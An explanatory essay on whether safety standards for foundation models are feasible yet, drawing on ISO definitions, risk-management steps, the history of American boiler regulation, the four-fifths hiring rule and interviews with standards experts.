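# Safety standards for foundation models: whether there is agreement on good practice, and whether standards can keep up with the technology

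## What standards are and what they would have to say about foundation models

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws often call foundation models general-purpose AI models. A safety standard for them would be an agreed document on how to find, measure and address the harms they could cause. Aviation, food production and nuclear power have had such documents for decades. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether anyone can write a good one for foundation models yet, since the models change within months and standards usually take years to develop.

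### One model, many products

The term "foundation model" comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and other people build on it, by training it further on their own data or by giving it written instructions. Any defect in the model therefore passes to everything built on it. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use bias as an example. A biased hiring program harms applicants to the company that uses it, whereas bias in a language model reaches every business and individual who relies on that model.

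A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models in existence at a given time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) used roughly this definition. Under it, a model can lose its frontier status because a better one has appeared, even though any dangers it had remain. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) instead uses "frontier" for highly capable foundation models that could have sufficiently dangerous abilities.

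Foundation models have so many uses that it is hard to say what a standard should make safe. A child's car seat has one use and a foreseeable kind of accident, so a standard can describe the crash it must withstand. A single language model may help with homework, screen job applicants and write software for a hospital, and its developer knows few of these uses in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) warns that a model's test results do not guarantee the same behaviour in real conditions or predict what happens once someone modifies the model. Testing each finished product is easier to reason about, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but the company selling the product can usually do little to examine the model underneath.

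A standard can also be written for the organisation, setting out who is responsible for what and which checks come before a release. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is written this way. This approach avoids having to list every use, but its requirements are less closely tied to what any particular model does.

### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2004 and confirmed again in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2004). It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The document provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results", for common and repeated use, with the aim of achieving the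 best degree of order in a given setting. To reach consensus under ISO/IEC procedures, members must resolve substantial objections. Organisations with such formal procedures are called standards bodies, and they include ISO, IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

A note to the definition of a standard matters more for foundation models than the definition itself. According to the note, standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience" (*Concepts, terms, definitions*, from Croatia's national standards body, HZN). Much of the argument about AI is over whether such results exist.

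Unlike a standard, a law is adopted by a public authority and binds everyone it covers. A code of practice recommends ways of working. It can be a standard or be separate from one, as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is. A technical specification sets out in more detail exactly what to build or test and, where appropriate, should include the procedure for checking the result. Groups outside the formal standards bodies often write these specifications. For example, the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, plans specifications that would turn international standards into criteria an assessor can apply, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

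A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer can adopt one without agreement from anyone outside the company. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares these policies with international risk management standards and finds the frameworks more specific to frontier models. For instance, they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. But they often omit the company's definition of risk and its reasons for setting thresholds where it did.

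People also use the word "standard" more loosely. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage uses it to mean a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", whether or not a standards body has approved it. This usage is common in AI policy and causes some confusion, because one person who calls for standards may want an ISO committee while another would accept an industry agreement.

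### Steps, results and designs

A process standard sets out the steps an organisation must follow without fixing the result. For example, a rule might require restaurant staff to check and record the fridge temperature twice a day. A performance standard fixes a result and leaves the method open, like a limit on contaminants in milk that each dairy can meet in its own way. A prescriptive standard fixes the design or method itself, as a railway gauge standard does by setting the distance between the rails.

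For a foundation model, a process standard might require the developer to test the model's hacking ability before release and record the results. A performance standard might require the model to refuse a given share of dangerous requests in a named test. A prescriptive standard might require a particular method of encryption for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

The type of standard affects how long it lasts and how much it guarantees. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) transcribes a panel on this subject at a summit in India in February 2026. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, argued there that a good process for finding and judging risks can outlast the models it was written for, though the specific tests will need updating. But a company can follow every step of such a process and still release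 something dangerous. A performance standard addresses this weakness only if people trust the measurement behind it. Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI tests, told the panel that such a measurement needs a classification of hazards, test data and a way to score the answers. Even then, it yields only an estimate of how likely a risky behaviour is under stated conditions.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

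Some standards need no enforcement. Etienne Chaponniere of the phone chipmaker Qualcomm said on the same panel that a telecoms product cannot ship unless it complies, because it has to work with everyone else's equipment. AI safety standards have no such built-in incentive, so the pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere.

Law is the most direct source of a standard's binding force. Roberts and Ziosi explain that legislators who cite a standard in a statute make it an obligation and avoid drafting the technical detail themselves. In AI, the law has sometimes come before the standard. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind told the Digital Watch panel that regulation already refers to standards that do not exist, and Meserole noted that some US states require frontier developers to have a safety framework without specifying what goes in it.

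The EU uses a softer mechanism called the presumption of conformity. The law states a requirement in general terms, and CEN and CENELEC write a standard that spells out one way of meeting it. Authorities then presume that a company that follows the standard has met the requirement. A company may choose another way, but it then has to show that its approach meets the requirement. According to Roberts and Ziosi, European standards now in preparation will have this effect under the EU's AI Act.

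Markets can also create pressure to meet standards. Conformity assessment means checking whether an organisation or product meets a standard. The developer or an outsider can do the checking, and in certification an outside body issues a certificate. OpenAI's standards lead, Esther Tetruashvily, said on the panel that the company had just obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's government pointed out that it had not needed to. A certificate reassures customers, sometimes more than it should. In *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), an article from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, the auditor Franki Hackett warned that a security certificate and a famous vendor do not show that a customer has set up the model safely in its own business.

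Buyers can go further and make a standard a condition of purchase. The UK government plans to build a self-assessment tool for AI management into its procurement rules, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. In some industries, one dominant buyer can change practices across a whole supply chain this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because buyers are spread across every sector and none is dominant. Brundage would also look to investors and to insurers, who could offer lower premiums to developers that meet a higher standard.

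Standards can also take effect through the courts, though more slowly. When someone sues over an injury, a judge or jury may have to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. An accepted standard is useful evidence of what reasonable care required, though it seldom settles the case alone. According to Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, an electrician who wires a building to code and a physician who follows clinical guidelines both work within a framework that defines "reasonable". Fathom finds no equivalent for AI, and for generative models in particular.

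### The five steps of risk management

Most safety standards organise their requirements around the same sequence of work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide it into five steps, following ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in any organisation. They also note that most AI risk management standards predate foundation models and were written for narrower systems. In one of their examples, which shows what each step involves, a criminal group uses a model to attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

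1. Planning. The developer sets the scope of the exercise, its objectives and the criteria it will judge by. A standard could fix which misuses the developer has to consider, and who answers for the model once other companies build on it. Laws sometimes settle part of the scope with a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model falls under a rule.

2. Identification. The developer looks for the ways harm could come about. Here the group might use the model to collect email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing messages. A standard could fix the method of search and the contents of the written register of risks. Engineers have established methods for this, such as going through a process part by part and asking what would follow from "more", "less" or "no" flow at each point. Those methods suit bounded systems with a clear intended design, which a foundation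 model is not.

3. Analysis. The developer estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. AI companies rely heavily on evaluations, tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A standard could fix how hard the testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, who does the testing and how they report it. This would help, because small differences in the wording of a test can change the score. It would not be enough, since a test of malware writing shows nothing about how many criminals would use the model or how well their victims defend themselves.

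4. Risk evaluation. The developer compares the estimate with its criteria and decides whether to accept the risk. Despite the name, this step involves no testing; what AI companies call evaluations belong to analysis. A standard could fix the level of acceptable risk, or could simply require the developer to choose one beforehand and leave a margin for error.

5. Mitigation. The developer reduces the risk, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or watching for suspicious use. It then repeats the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable. A standard could fix a minimum set of safeguards, or the evidence needed to show that they work. Such evidence is thin for now, because many of the safeguards are new.

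The whole sequence depends on a risk acceptance criterion, which is a rule set in advance for deciding whether a remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Older industries can express theirs in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Such a threshold might require extra safeguards once a model can help a novice write working ransomware, without setting a tolerable number of additional attacks per year.

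### "What good looks like"

People in policy and in assurance, which means checking whether a system deserves trust, often say the purpose of a standard is to define "what good looks like". Lee and Amanda Craig of Microsoft both used the phrase on the India panel. UKAS, the body that accredits certifiers in Britain, set up a committee to define this for AI management certificates. The phrase is also used outside AI. NHS England's *What Good Looks Like framework* (2021) gives English health organisations seven measures of success in digital technology, with advice that includes getting rid of fax machines. Rahim, in *What does good look like?*, welcomed the framework for two different purposes, measuring progress and setting a threshold for what is acceptable.

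Agreement on good practice for foundation models can mean agreement on which risks matter, which practices reduce them, or how much remaining risk is acceptable. The list of risks depends partly on values, and Tetruashvily told the panel that different countries may draw up different lists. Research can establish whether a practice works, at least in principle. The acceptable level of risk is harder to settle, because evidence can inform that decision but not make it. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a vocabulary for standards committees, includes this judgement in its definition of "safety" as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". On the panel, Weiss similarly separated the scientific side of "good enough" from the political side. A test can supply a likelihood of harm, but someone still has to decide whether it is low enough, and she expected the answer to differ by sector.

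Agreement on risks and practices does not guarantee agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could both worry about ransomware and install the same monitoring, yet disagree about whether to release a model that occasionally gets past it. The term "good practice" can obscure this difference. The UK government's 2023 guide to "what good policy might look like" listed nine sets of practices, including setting risk thresholds, but left companies to decide where the thresholds should lie. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cautioned that certifying AI assurance methods too early could suggest a consensus "where it does not exist".

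People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do now. Some think detailed standards for the newest models are premature and want standards bodies to keep to problems that are already well understood. Others want to standardise risk management now, arguing that its steps stay the same as models change. A third group would let developers write the standards, since they know the models best and can revise the standards as they learn. A fourth wants governments to act before consensus forms, because serious harm may come first.

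## What has to be settled before a safety standard is useful

The people who hold these four positions disagree partly about what has to be in place before a standard can improve safety. People have to agree on the harm and know roughly how it comes about. They need a measurement that tracks the harm, a criterion for how much risk to accept, and safeguards that work. The technology has to stay much the same for long enough to apply the rules to it. Someone has to be able to check compliance, and companies need a reason to comply.

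Steam boilers are a useful test of this list because American engineers and lawmakers spent about a century trying to stop them from exploding, and historians know a good deal about why the early attempts failed.

### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

If people don't know how a harm comes about, they are liable to guard against the wrong thing. High-pressure boilers spread on American steamboats early in the nineteenth century, and many exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 2,562 deaths in 233 explosions from 1816 to 1848, according to an essay by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, first published in 1992 and reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers did not know why the boilers exploded. One popular but false theory was that water inside the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. A standard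 based on that theory would have guarded against hydrogen instead of the real cause.

From 1831 to 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to investigate boiler explosions, at one point blowing up test boilers in a quarry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts that the team disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. Few steamboat crews heard about the findings, partly because the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report. But the crews already knew from experience that explosions tended to follow low water, even though they could not explain why. So the writers of a standard can manage without a complete theory if they know enough to say what to prevent.

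Safety inspections are of little use without a good measurement. The first federal boiler law, in 1838, required inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them, and Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection of a boiler essentially useless on its own. A second law, in 1852, required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which the inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working level. This test tracks the harm closely because it strains the metal in the same way steam pressure does. The rate at which a language model refuses dangerous requests is a less direct measure of harm. It is useful only if models that refuse more often also contribute to fewer injuries. Otherwise, a developer can raise the score without making anyone safer.

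Someone also has to decide in advance which results are good enough, or people will apply their own criteria. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one steamboat safety bill, said that he had travelled widely without an accident and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order. A developer who chooses the passing mark after running a test is similarly applying their own criterion, with the added temptation to set it low because a product is waiting to ship.

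Safeguards can fail for two reasons, and those on early boilers failed for both. Engineers fitted valves to release excess steam and lead plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated. Leveson writes in the IEEE PSES reprint that explosions kept increasing because the designers did not understand what went on inside a boiler. They had also assumed that operators would be careful and competent, but many had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices. The 1852 law dealt with operator interference by requiring an extra valve in a locked case.

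A safeguard that addressed the cause did better. The pump that fed water to a steamboat's boilers originally ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fires going at the dock, so the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Most explosions therefore happened at or near docks. By 1852 many boats had a separate pump, known as the "doctor", which supplied water while the boat stood still.

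Steamboat boilers were easier to set rules for because they were much alike. By the end of the 1830s builders had settled on a simple high-pressure engine fed by a row of cylindrical boilers, and later improvements were gradual, so a rule about plates or water supply also applied to the next year's boats. A language model can change whenever its developer updates it or a customer trains it further, and a certificate issued before the change may no longer describe it accurately.

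Inspectors need to be both competent and independent. Under the 1838 law, the boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars per inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the job. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The 1852 law created a federal inspection service, which owners on the western rivers had wanted partly because the government would pay.

Even a sound standard with able inspectors achieves little if companies can ignore it. The 1838 law was meant to give owners a reason to comply by treating an explosion as evidence of their negligence, but few victims sued, in part because many owners had no money to pay damages. *NB-132*, a set of model rules from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors for places without a boiler law, opens with the warning that safety guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated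 by law". The National Board is an organisation of government inspectors, and its view may be too strong as a general rule, since insurers and customers can also press companies to comply.

To measure the effect of the two steamboat laws, Langlois and colleagues compiled explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, the average explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 was a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. But the rate had already fallen by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852, probably because of better machinery and management. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the pressure test, the new inspectors and the locked valves, because all three were introduced together. It does suggest that a safety law with a real test and paid inspectors can reduce explosions when a law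 without them cannot.

### The American boiler code

The 1852 law did not cover factories and railways, where boilers kept exploding. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports 159 explosions in 1880, the year the society was founded, and more than 2,000 in its first decade. Typical working pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Britain enforced high standards earlier than the United States. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, though these figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country.

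In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. No state then had a legal code for boilers, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Massachusetts set up a five-man board to write one, and Ohio followed with its own law in 1911. That year ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a uniform national code. The committee that wrote it included boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer, and its chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME published the 114-page first edition in 1915.

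By that time several of the seven conditions held. People agreed that exploding boilers were a harm, and engineers had understood the basic behaviour of steam in a boiler for decades. Inspectors had a pressure test that had been in use for more than sixty years. There was also an earlier standard to draw on. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* records that a boiler insurance company in Hartford wrote standards in 1888 and the manufacturers' association adopted them the next year. The committee kept the object manageable by covering only stationary boilers. Some railway managers had wanted different inspection requirements for locomotive boilers, which got a separate section in 1921.

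Agreement on the limits themselves did not last. Some manufacturers objected to any restriction on steam pressure, and other critics called the code too complicated. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest "state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. ASME published the code anyway, and there might have been no code if it had waited for every manufacturer to be satisfied.

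The states also disagreed with one another. A boiler built for sale in several states needed a stamp from each, and an inspector in one state might refuse a boiler that an inspector in another had passed, according to Engineered Systems' *Data Reports Preserving the Boiler Industry's Past and Registering the Future*. The head of a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws said he had seen a boiler with 22 stamps.

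The code helped create the agreement and the inspectors that had been missing. In 1916 ASME formed a committee of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. In 1919 a group of chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to give inspectors a common qualification. Its first leader, Carl Myers, described it as the code's "enforcement body". By 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors and its stamp was on 20,000 boilers. Compliance became a legal requirement state by state, and by the early 2000s, ASME reports, 49 of the 50 states had written parts of the code into law.

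Agreement on the physics came before the boiler code, while much of the agreement on rules and inspection came after it. This history gives some support to both sides of the argument about foundation models. It is evidence that a standard can be introduced without full consensus and gain it later. It gives less support to writing detailed rules while the causes of harm are still obscure, because the committee was codifying what others had already learned. Even in the 1960s, according to ASME (1969), the committee did no research of its own and relied on a separate body funded by manufacturers and users. The knowledge behind the code had also come slowly, and thousands of people died in the meantime. Boilers are also a biased sample, because they are a success story and people write fewer histories of standards that failed.

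O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing about standards for advanced AI, say that in the United States, experts in an industry usually converge on good practice first, a private standards organisation then writes it down, and the law later refers to the result. With boilers, though, Massachusetts and Ohio legislated before the national code existed, and the conflict between state rules was one reason to want a national code. A commenter on their article added that standards seldom influence the leading companies and mostly spread those companies' practices to everyone else. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to use a standard to make the most advanced models safer.

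### How much risk to tolerate

ASME's boiler committee aimed for "reasonably certain protection of life and property", in the words of ASME (1944), a later code for pressure vessels. It didn't set an acceptable number of explosions per year. It used a safety factor to be cautious, which is the ratio of the stress that would break the metal to the stress the rules allow.

The stress around the wall of a thin-walled cylinder is *pD*/2*t*, where *p* is the pressure, *D* the diameter and *t* the wall thickness. Suppose the steel breaks at 60,000 pounds per square inch. A safety factor of 4 allows a stress of 15,000, so a boiler 60 inches across that runs at 150 pounds per square inch needs a wall 0.3 inches thick, ignoring the weakness of the seams. A factor of 3.5 raises the allowed stress to about 17,100 and reduces the wall to about 0.26 inches, which saves an eighth of the metal.

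The choice between 4 and 3.5 is partly technical. ASME admitted in its 1969 guide that the larger factor had "really reflected lack of knowledge", and that better stress analysis could replace part of the factor. In 1999 it lowered the factor from 4 to 3.5 for ordinary pressure vessels, based on technical work in WRC's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998). But Indiana's boiler rules board refused to let owners use the new figure to justify higher pressures or thinner walls in existing vessels. The board had the same engineering evidence as everyone else but was less willing to rely on it for old equipment.

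ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guidance for committees on how to write safety into standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues prefer it for that reason to ISO 31000, which covers any effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

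Testing alone cannot determine the tolerable level of risk, because the definition rests on values. Even if everyone agreed that a machine would kill one user in a million each year, whether that was tolerable would depend on what the machine was for, who bore the risk, whether they chose it and what the alternatives were. People accept risks on a motorcycle that they would not accept from an airline. The words "current" and "context" in the definition also matter, since a level that the public accepted in 1914 may be intolerable now. A standards committee can write down a level that society has already accepted, or propose one and see whether governments and the public accept it, but it has no special authority to decide for them.

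ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, is an example of how this works when the use is known. It requires the manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account regulation and the state of the art. The manufacturer first writes down what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. For a pump that delivers a painkiller to hospital patients, the manufacturer knows that the users will mostly be nurses and can list what might go wrong, such as a nurse entering 10 millilitres an hour instead of 1. It can estimate how often that happens, add a limit on the dose, and check whether the limit works. If some risk remains above the criterion, the manufacturer can weigh it against the medical benefit, which makes sense because the patient who bears the risk also gets the pain relief.

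The developer of a foundation model can't complete the first step in the same way, because it knows few of the model's uses in advance. The person who benefits is also often not the person at risk. For example, a student may get help with an essay from the same model that a scammer uses to write a phishing email to a stranger. Ziosi and colleagues call methods for foreseeing misuse of frontier models immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompt, its tools and the other systems it works with. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

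A developer can still set a limit for one specific misuse, such as helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The US standards agency NIST takes a related approach with profiles for particular uses and sectors. But because a foundation model's uses are open-ended, no single calculation can show, at least for now, whether the whole model is safe enough. A standard made up of separate limits would also miss any misuse nobody had thought of.

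### A precise number for fairness

A clear number does not always settle disagreement about tolerable risk. The four-fifths rule for hiring is an example. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rough test of whether a hiring procedure disadvantages one group. The employer works out the share of applicants selected from each group and divides the lower share by the higher. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

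Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer selects 50 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.36, and 0.36 divided by 0.50 is 0.72, which is below 0.8, so the procedure fails the test. If the employer had selected 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the procedure would have passed.

Anyone can repeat this calculation and get the same answer, but the ratio gives limited information. An employer who selected 50 of 1,000 men and 36 of 1,000 women would also get 0.72, although the gap between the rates would be 1.4 percentage points instead of 14. With only ten applicants of each sex, selecting five men and four women passes, but selecting three women instead of four lowers the ratio to 0.6. The agencies' guidelines allow for such problems and don't rely on the ratio alone. An employer who fails can still defend the procedure by showing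 that it is relevant to the job.

The 0.8 threshold is a choice about how much difference to tolerate before asking for an explanation, and other countries have not made the same choice. Under British and EU law, a court considers whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it. Neither sets a fixed ratio. Opinion can also shift within one country. In April 2025, a US executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that are neutral on paper but have unequal effects, the kind of discrimination the four-fifths rule was meant to detect. Roberts and Ziosi point out that people disagree about what counts as fair, and that discrimination law varies widely between jurisdictions and may not cover harmful stereotypes.

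A model that writes free text raises a further problem, because it may not be selecting anyone. If it wrote job references for a hundred men and a hundred women with identical records, it might more often call the men "brilliant" and the women "supportive". Nobody has won or lost a job yet, so there are no selection rates to compare. A tester could count how often "brilliant" appears in each set and apply the 0.8 ratio to those counts, but the result might change if the tester chose another word. The four-fifths rule was designed for harms in which a system allocates jobs or money unfairly, which Roberts and Ziosi separate from harms like this one, in which a system misrepresents or stereotypes a group.

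The rule becomes usable again once an employer builds the model into a program that accepts or rejects applicants. The ratio then describes that employer's procedure, including its instructions and applicants. Another employer could use the same model and get a different ratio, so one employer's pass is weak evidence about the model itself.

### Evidence that would show the conditions hold

Foundation models could meet these conditions for some harms but not others, so evidence that they do has to concern a particular harm. Preventing the theft of a model's weights, for example, has much in common with ordinary computer security, whereas the effect of chatbots on political opinion raises quite different questions of measurement and values.

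| Condition | Evidence that foundation models meet it |
|---|---|
| An agreed harm and a known way it comes about | Experts with different employers and from different countries independently name the same harm, and incident records or experiments trace the steps from the model to the injury |
| A measurement that tracks the harm | Models with worse scores go on to cause more of the harm in use, and separate laboratories get similar scores for the same model |
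| A risk acceptance criterion | A written limit, fixed before testing, that a body with public authority has endorsed and that assessors can apply to an actual release |
| Safeguards known to work | Trials in which skilled attackers and ordinary users try to get past the safeguard, plus a comparison of harm with and without it in real use |
| A stable object | Test results that still predict behaviour after updates, new tools or further training by customers, or a reliable way to tell when a change calls for a new test |
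| Someone able to check | Independent assessors with enough access reach the same finding about the same model, and detect faults that testers have planted |
| A reason to comply | Developers delay or change a release to meet the standard, and those who ignore it lose customers, insurance or legal permission to sell |

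## The view that detailed standards for the newest models are premature

Some researchers and officials think too few of these conditions are in place for the newest models. They argue that a committee that sets a test now may well choose the wrong one, and that companies and auditors could keep using it for years. They want standards bodies to write down what people already know how to do and leave the newest problems to groups that can revise their work quickly. Few of them oppose all rules in the meantime.

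### Fifty interviews about fairness

Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, published the main study behind this view in May 2025. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Some write standards in bodies such as ISO, some use them in government or business, and some work for rival groups such as industry consortia. They chose this mix because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. One interviewee said that some standards-makers see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

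The interviews used one case, standards for making language models fairer. Researchers had studied bias in AI for years, so this topic was more likely than most to be ready for standards. But most of their findings concerned programs that sort people or things into categories. Engineers can rebalance such a program's training data, adjust its training or correct its outputs. These remedies are harder to apply to a model that writes free text for many purposes.

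The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help, but they described four problems.

Adoption of standards was low, although companies had begun to use one exception, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Consortia and government institutes also publish guidance that serves much the same purpose as a standard. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice, and a company can pick the least demanding document. Certification might encourage adoption, but interviewees doubted that a certificate for a frequently updated model would keep its value for long.

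Fairness also involves values, but standards committees are used to settling disputes on technical grounds. One interviewee said a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in the UK. An ISO/IEC report on bias in AI avoids this difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, and does not deal directly with fairness.

The ISO/IEC committee on AI had 45 countries as full members and 25 as observers, but one interviewee said that some people spend 80 hours a week on standards, paid by big technology companies, while experts from civil society struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Each country has one vote, so a multinational company can gain influence by placing its experts on several national committees. Interviewees said that OpenAI was largely absent. That has changed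 at least in part, since by February 2026 OpenAI had a standards lead and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The last problem was speed, as ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write. Efforts to include more people had made the work slower, because newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. ISO and IEC have a quicker route, in which an outside organisation submits a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi consider even this route slow for AI, and they worry that its lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the rules they want.

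Roberts and Ziosi say that they did not design the case to be representative. They chose interviewees for the variety of their views, so the interviews can reveal a problem but can't show what share of experts see it. Experts probably disagree more about fairness than they would about protecting a model's weights from thieves, so the finding about values may not carry over to other topics. The finding about speed is more likely to carry over, because a committee follows the same procedures whatever the topic. ISO paid for the research through a grant, though the conclusion gives ISO a smaller role than some of its members might like.

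### The trailing edge and the leading edge

Roberts and Ziosi think formal standards bodies should keep to well-established problems, which they call "trailing-edge", mainly through process and management standards. Consortia and government AI institutes would handle "leading-edge" problems at the limit of current research, such as how to test the newest models, by writing technical specifications that fill in the detail.

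A standard for a shipping container can give the dimensions and required strength, and a manufacturer needs little else to build and test one. A standard for language models might instead require a developer to evaluate each model for certain hazards, using a test supplied by a consortium such as MLCommons. If the test stopped working, MLCommons could replace it without anyone revising the standard.

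Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first was to let newer groups replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO tried to write standards and mostly lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, and there is no such incentive for AI safety standards. Roberts and Ziosi therefore want to keep the formal bodies, which already have ties to governments and certifiers. The second alternative was for the formal bodies to work faster. This could weaken the consensus procedures that set them apart, and they would probably still be slower than a consortium.

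This argument makes two claims that are easy to confuse: that formal bodies are too slow, and that nobody knows enough yet to write a detailed standard. The interviews are good evidence for the first. If the second is true, a consortium will only write the wrong specification sooner. A defender could answer that a quick group also finds its mistakes sooner and can correct them easily.

Groups that can act quickly have less authority, however. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares several possible groupings of government institutes. It rates a group of countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety, as high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and proposes that this group could set safety thresholds for frontier models. Low legitimacy is a serious drawback here because those thresholds would determine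 how much risk everyone else bears. Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA in 2026, reports a similar doubt that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

Standards bodies that address only settled matters may also end up writing standards for the previous generation of products. ISO and IEC published TS 12791, a specification on treating unwanted bias, in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. It does not focus on language models, and Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to them. They propose that formal bodies write more general standards, which go out of date more slowly. They do not offer a test for when a new problem has become settled enough to standardize.

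### Two British statements, and what came after

On 18 March 2025, Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spoke at a standards summit in London. Hersey (2025) reported in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* that Ilott thought people should not expect mature standards for the AI already in use while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive systems. The programme for the summit, the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025), similarly described answers about good practice for foundation models as "at a nascent stage".

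Six months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had published *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper on a planned British AI bill. The institute had consulted companies, universities and civil society groups. It found no consensus on which risks were most pressing and thought that widely established standards for safe frontier AI had yet to emerge. It called it "premature" to define thresholds in primary legislation, meaning an Act of Parliament. One example was the compute threshold, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, and small models can also learn harmful abilities. The institute wanted Parliament to leave such details to bodies that could update them.

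AISI has since moved some way towards defining good practice. AISI (2026) reported from a meeting in Seoul that an international network of government institutes that includes AISI had completed its first guidance document on best practice in 2026. On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers the practices it considers most urgent and how it will work on them with industry. Neither document is a formal standard, so both are consistent with what Ilott said. AISI's leadership has also changed, and by December 2025 Adam Beaumont was its interim director, according to the British technology department, DSIT. The UK government said that month that it still preferred flexible regulators to "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules".

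The 2024 position paper is better evidence of what a mixed group could agree on at the time than of the Tony Blair Institute's view today. According to an editor's note, its co-authors did not necessarily agree with every point. Its first-listed author, Jakob Mökander, later worked with Ziosi and others on *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. Two prominent holders of this view thus went on to compare developers' policies with formal standards, hoping to improve both.

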